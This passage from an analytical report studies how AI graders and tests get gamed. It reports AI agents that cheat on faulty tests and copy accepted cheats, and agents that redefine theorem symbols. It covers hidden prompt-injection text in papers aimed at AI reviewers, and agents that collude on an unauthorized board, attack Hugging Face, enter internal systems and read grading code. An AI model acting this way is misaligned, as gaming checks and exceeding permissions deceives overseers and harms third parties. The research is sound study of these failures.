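Submitters also learn from one another. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

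When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence, which told the teams that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record without the sentence. Announcing the scoring rule was enough to increase cheating, even though the instructions still prohibited it.

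Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect differed between models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, because in another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, so the overall figures mostly reflect one model.

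A visible cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the cheat's label. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and 68% still copied it when an added note explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. An accurate grader therefore doesn't stop cheating from spreading if rejected submissions stay visible. Truong and colleagues' model of leakage covers what developers learn about the test tasks, whereas these agents learned which grading errors they could exploit.

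Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had seen the cheat succeed. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In another experiment, without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised the share who cheated from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated. But when agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty.

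Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in a separate experiment at Google DeepMind, the agents found one themselves. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, 100 agents were told not to cheat as they worked on 71 mathematics problems, and a shared library published every accepted proof. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The theorem's text stayed the same, and the checker did not detect the change. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that other agents reverse-engineered the false proofs in the library and recorded the method for later use. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

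### How far a training run resembles an auction

Some of the theory carries over from bidders to models in training. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a trait that doesn't affect quality, such as how confident an answer sounds, is normally distributed in the original model's answers with variance v, and each unit of it adds α to the score. Raising the trait's average by m creates a KL divergence of m²/(2v). If the developer subtracts c points from the reward per unit of divergence, training maximizes

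αm − c × m²/(2v),

so the trait rises by m = αv/c. This is the same expression as for the bidder whose gaming cost was m²/(2k), with a gaming ability of k = v/c. Doubling the penalty halves the inflation, and traits that already vary a lot between answers are the easiest to inflate.

A bidder also differs from a model in training because it spends its own resources on gaming and can stay out of a contest it expects to lose. It can work out its best response to an announced rule in advance, whereas training can reinforce only behaviour the model has already produced, so a profitable trick the model never tries goes unrewarded. Vaid's agents resemble bidders even less, because their training had already ended and they received no reward beyond a label. A profit-maximizing bidder would copy any trick that worked, regardless of the audit result for someone else's bid, unless it feared a penalty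 itself.

Heavy training against a flawed grader may make models act more like bidders. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that had often cheated successfully during training. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it carried out long sequences of harmful actions to complete tasks. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour offered no reward. OpenAI calls reasoning about how feedback or oversight works "metagaming" and warns that metagaming may not stay visible in written reasoning as training continues.

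Most training experiments also follow one model at a time, so they can show a fall in average quality but not whether gaming puts a worse submitter ahead of a better one, which a buyer or a conference needs to know. A developer can stop training when scores from a better grader start to fall and return to an earlier version of the model, but a buyer can't limit how many drafts a bidder tests before submitting one.

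## Gaming of AI graders observed in real use

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't rerun a contest to see how it would have ended without gaming. They usually find only the gaming that someone failed to hide, and they seldom have a measure of true quality to compare with the scores. The available cases are worth studying mainly when they avoid one of these problems.

### AI reviews at a real conference

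*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also examined the actual reviews from ICLR 2026, which let reviewers use language models. A detection program classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated. As a check, the researchers found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. The program had flagged 50 of them.

The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how similar the reviews of different papers were. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AI reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is statistically clear but small, since two random AI reviews are more alike than two random other reviews only about 58% of the time. Part of the difference arises because AI reviews are longer. Among reviews of similar length,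 the averages were 0.480 and 0.471.

In the study's simulations, where GPT-5.1 reviewed every paper with the same prompt, the similarity was 0.646. Real AI reviews probably vary more because reviewers use different models and prompts. This variety gives some protection against gaming, and a conference would lose that protection if it replaced its reviewers' chatbots with a single official grader.

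AI scores also predicted acceptance less well than human scores did. The table shows how often a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| Papers with at least | Number of papers | Human reviews | AI reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of each kind | 8,015 | 82.2% | 71.0% | 88.4% |
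| Two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 79.8% | 75.1% | 87.9% |

Much of the gap in the first row probably comes from averaging. Papers had about four reviews each, so a paper with one AI review typically had three human ones. An average of three scores is more reliable than a single score. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was 5 points instead of 11.

Even the smaller gap doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse judges of quality. The people who decide on acceptance read the reviews first and may discount any that look AI-generated. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. In an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The ICLR data also don't show which authors wrote their papers with AI reviewers in mind, so they don't measure how much gaming took place.

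### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Some authors have tried to game AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. The text was invisible to human readers and asked for a positive review. This is strong evidence of intent, because an author has little other reason to hide a request for praise. But it doesn't show whether any AI reviewer followed the instructions, or how many other authors hid instructions that went undetected.

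*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that most conferences now forbid such instructions and reject papers that contain them. The 2026 call for papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, does so explicitly. These bans don't cover ordinary rewriting, because authors may use language models to improve their prose. The rewriting experiments raised scores without any hidden text, so a ban may mainly push authors towards a method that leaves no evidence.

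ICML 2026 also restricted reviewers' use of language models. Authors could choose whether their reviewers were allowed to use them, and some reviewers agreed not to. The organizers watermarked the PDFs to catch reviewers who broke that agreement. They flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers connected to the reviewers responsible, about 2% of submissions. These rejections punished reviewers for using AI, not authors for hiding instructions.

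However, the watermark was itself a hidden instruction for any language model reading the PDF to include certain phrases in its review. The flagged reviews therefore show that hidden text can influence real reviews at a major conference, but not that it can raise a paper's score, since a model may add a harmless phrase more readily than it changes its verdict.

Two conferences are running experiments on AI reviewing in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance, and senior committee members rate the reviews without knowing how each was produced. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows authors an AI review only after they have replied to the human ones, and asks them how accurate it is. The AI review has no effect on the decision, so the experiment can measure how accurate AI reviews are on ordinary papers, but not how accurate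 they would be if they counted toward decisions.

### Search systems built around the grader

Search research offers better evidence because human assessors and an AI grader have scored the same submissions. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, gives research teams a set of queries and a large collection of text. Each team submits runs, and each run contains a ranked list of passages for every query. A run can score up to 1, and it scores higher if it places the most relevant passages first.

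Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human assessors with an AI grader called Umbrela on 77 runs from 19 teams. Their rankings of the runs agreed closely, and the researchers concluded that Umbrela could replace human judgments for comparing runs.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed this using the same data. They measured agreement between the grader's ranking and the human ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of runs placed in the same order minus the share placed in opposite orders. Over all runs, τ was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about 5% of pairs. Among the 20 runs that humans rated highest, τ was only 0.51, and the rankings disagreed on 24% of pairs. The grader distinguished strong systems from weak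 ones well but was much less reliable at ranking the top systems, where teams compete to show progress.

Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit automatic grading. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o choose the best, using a published grading prompt. The run ranked 5th under Umbrela and 28th under human assessors. This is a rare real-world case in which the submitter's intention, the inflated score and a human score are all known, but it is only one run, and the assessors judged only 27 queries.

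Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used Umbrela in its own system. They reordered each run by Umbrela's relevance labels and graded it with the same labels.

| Runs compared | Original τ | τ after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered runs, τ was −0.40, so Umbrela and the human assessors ranked 7 of the 10 pairs in opposite orders. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors.

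The reordering also improved the runs' human scores, so it wasn't pure gaming. In a real entry, Clarke's team reordered the organizers' standard run with another grading prompt, and the run rose from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking. Using a grader inside a search system can therefore improve true quality while making that grader's scores less informative. A rule against the practice would keep the scores more informative but discourage a real improvement.

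The simulation probably overstates the damage to the ranking. Each system used the exact labels that later determined its score, whereas a real team would have to run the grader itself and might get slightly different labels. Reordering also made the systems more alike, and even human assessors can't reliably rank nearly equal systems on only 27 queries. The score inflation is harder to dismiss, since all twelve of those runs showed a gap of more than 0.2 points.

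### Leaked criteria and a panel of graders

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to systems that write reports with citations. Its AI grader checked each report for facts that human assessors had listed by hand for 19 requests, and checked whether the citations supported the text. The researchers built a system that could filter its sentences with the grader's own prompts or work directly from the assessors' list. With such inside knowledge, the system could reach nearly perfect scores.

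The researchers supplied this knowledge themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any real competitor had it. But a competitor may not need a leak. The researchers' system sometimes guessed an item on the list without seeing it, because a language model listing the important facts about a topic will name some of the same ones as an expert. The overlap is likely to be larger if a language model drafts the official list and people only edit it. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the criteria secret and using several different methods of evaluation.

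The TREC organizers have since adopted a compromise. According to Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, a panel of five language models replaced the single grader, while human assessors judged 22 of the 105 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues call the panel a reliable substitute when comparing whole runs, but find it noisier on individual queries.

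The published results support both the organizers and their critics. The same ten runs took the top ten places in the human and automatic rankings, and the same run came first in both. But the two rankings put 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten in opposite orders, or 24%, the same share as among the top 20 a year earlier. The results show how the panel performed on the runs that teams chose to submit, but not how it would perform against a determined attempt to exploit it. Human scores for some queries at least give the organizers a chance to notice such an attempt.

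### Choosing which model to enter on a leaderboard

A leaderboard can give inflated scores even when each grade is fair. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. These entry rules would cause the same problem with an AI grader.

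Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests one version gets no such bonus. The leaderboard can remove this bonus by discarding the private results and collecting new votes for the released version. Private testing also helps a company find the style that voters like, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage.

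The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and that scores for unreleased models would be of little use because the public couldn't try them. But the contest is still unequal if some developers can afford to build far more versions than others.

Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation rather than the model it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators responded by updating their policies and adding the public version, which ranked much lower. This comparison would not be possible if a company also tuned its public model for voters, because there would be no untuned version to compare it with.

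### AI agents that investigated their grader

Submitters can also try to find out how the grader works. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on 898 cybersecurity tasks with an automatic grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

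The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the expected answers. But a published paper about the test led them to believe that the grader would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to make their cheating pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the extra effort did not improve the agents' scores.

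The agents were responding to a rule that didn't exist. Unlike the developers in Truong and colleagues' model of secret tests, they could investigate what they didn't know, and they put their effort into that instead of the tasks. A designer who keeps a rule secret therefore also has to keep submitters from accessing the system that applies it.

Tasks that agents couldn't solve made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. When real effort can't raise the score, a submitter that cares only about the score has nothing to lose by gaming. METR found that some tasks were impossible by accident, because the software didn't allow the kind of attack the task required.

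Some of the agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the others. Most models of gaming leave out this kind of cooperation. In an ordinary contest, each submitter tries to raise its own score and has little reason to help its rivals.

METR inferred the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning, which may sometimes be incomplete or dishonest. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covered only those that had used the message board, so it shows why agents joined the attack but not how common the motive was among all agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists other reasons in a summary with the same title, including finding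 solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared login details.

A later episode better shows how common such behaviour was. 字母榜's *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, summarizes OpenAI's November follow-up report. Of 17,960 agents in two test runs on July 19, 79 read notes left by earlier agents, and five gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. Some of the five changed test settings or read the grading code. One noted that a human reviewer might object to its methods, but that an automatic system did the grading.

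### Gaming that nobody notices

The gaming that gets detected is probably clumsier than average. 字母榜 describes another case from July 2026, when OpenAI asked a model to prepare two spreadsheets about company acquisitions. The model gave the files names that read like a teacher's note saying the work deserved full marks. Two of the three AI graders gave full marks, one of them despite having identified faults in the work. OpenAI's researchers discovered the trick only because the scores were unusually high. A submitter who settled for slightly better scores might have escaped detection.

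It is hard to estimate the total number of cases from the number detected. If a conference finds gaming in 1% of papers, the true rate is 2% if it catches half of all cases, but 20% if it catches one in twenty. A random audit can narrow the estimate. If experts closely examine 300 randomly chosen papers and find no gaming, the true rate is probably below 1%. But this works only for gaming that experts can recognize, such as hidden text or invented results. They may miss a paper that was rewritten forty times for an AI grader, because it may look like any other well-written paper.

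Trends in detected gaming are also hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may be real progress, but a lower rate of detected cheating is convincing only if the tests would also catch cheating that a model tries to hide. Google's accidental penalty, for example, made shortcuts less visible without making them rarer.

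The lack of a measure of true quality is an even greater obstacle in hiring, grants and public tenders. An employer learns how well its hires perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. A funder may wait years for results from the projects it supported, and a buyer never sees the losing bids carried out. Even the rigged fertilizer auction in China was a clear case only because a criminal court had investigated it.

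An employer that sees job performance only for the people it hires may not notice that applicants are gaming its AI grader. Suppose the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top 10%. The people hired all have similar scores, so the correlation among them is only about 0.23, even if nobody games the grader. Now suppose gaming lowers the correlation among all applicants to 0.4. Among those hired, it falls to about 0.18. The employer would need well over a thousand hires to tell 0.18 from 0.23 with any confidence. It could learn much more by hiring a few applicants at random, but it would have to employ some people it expects to do badly.
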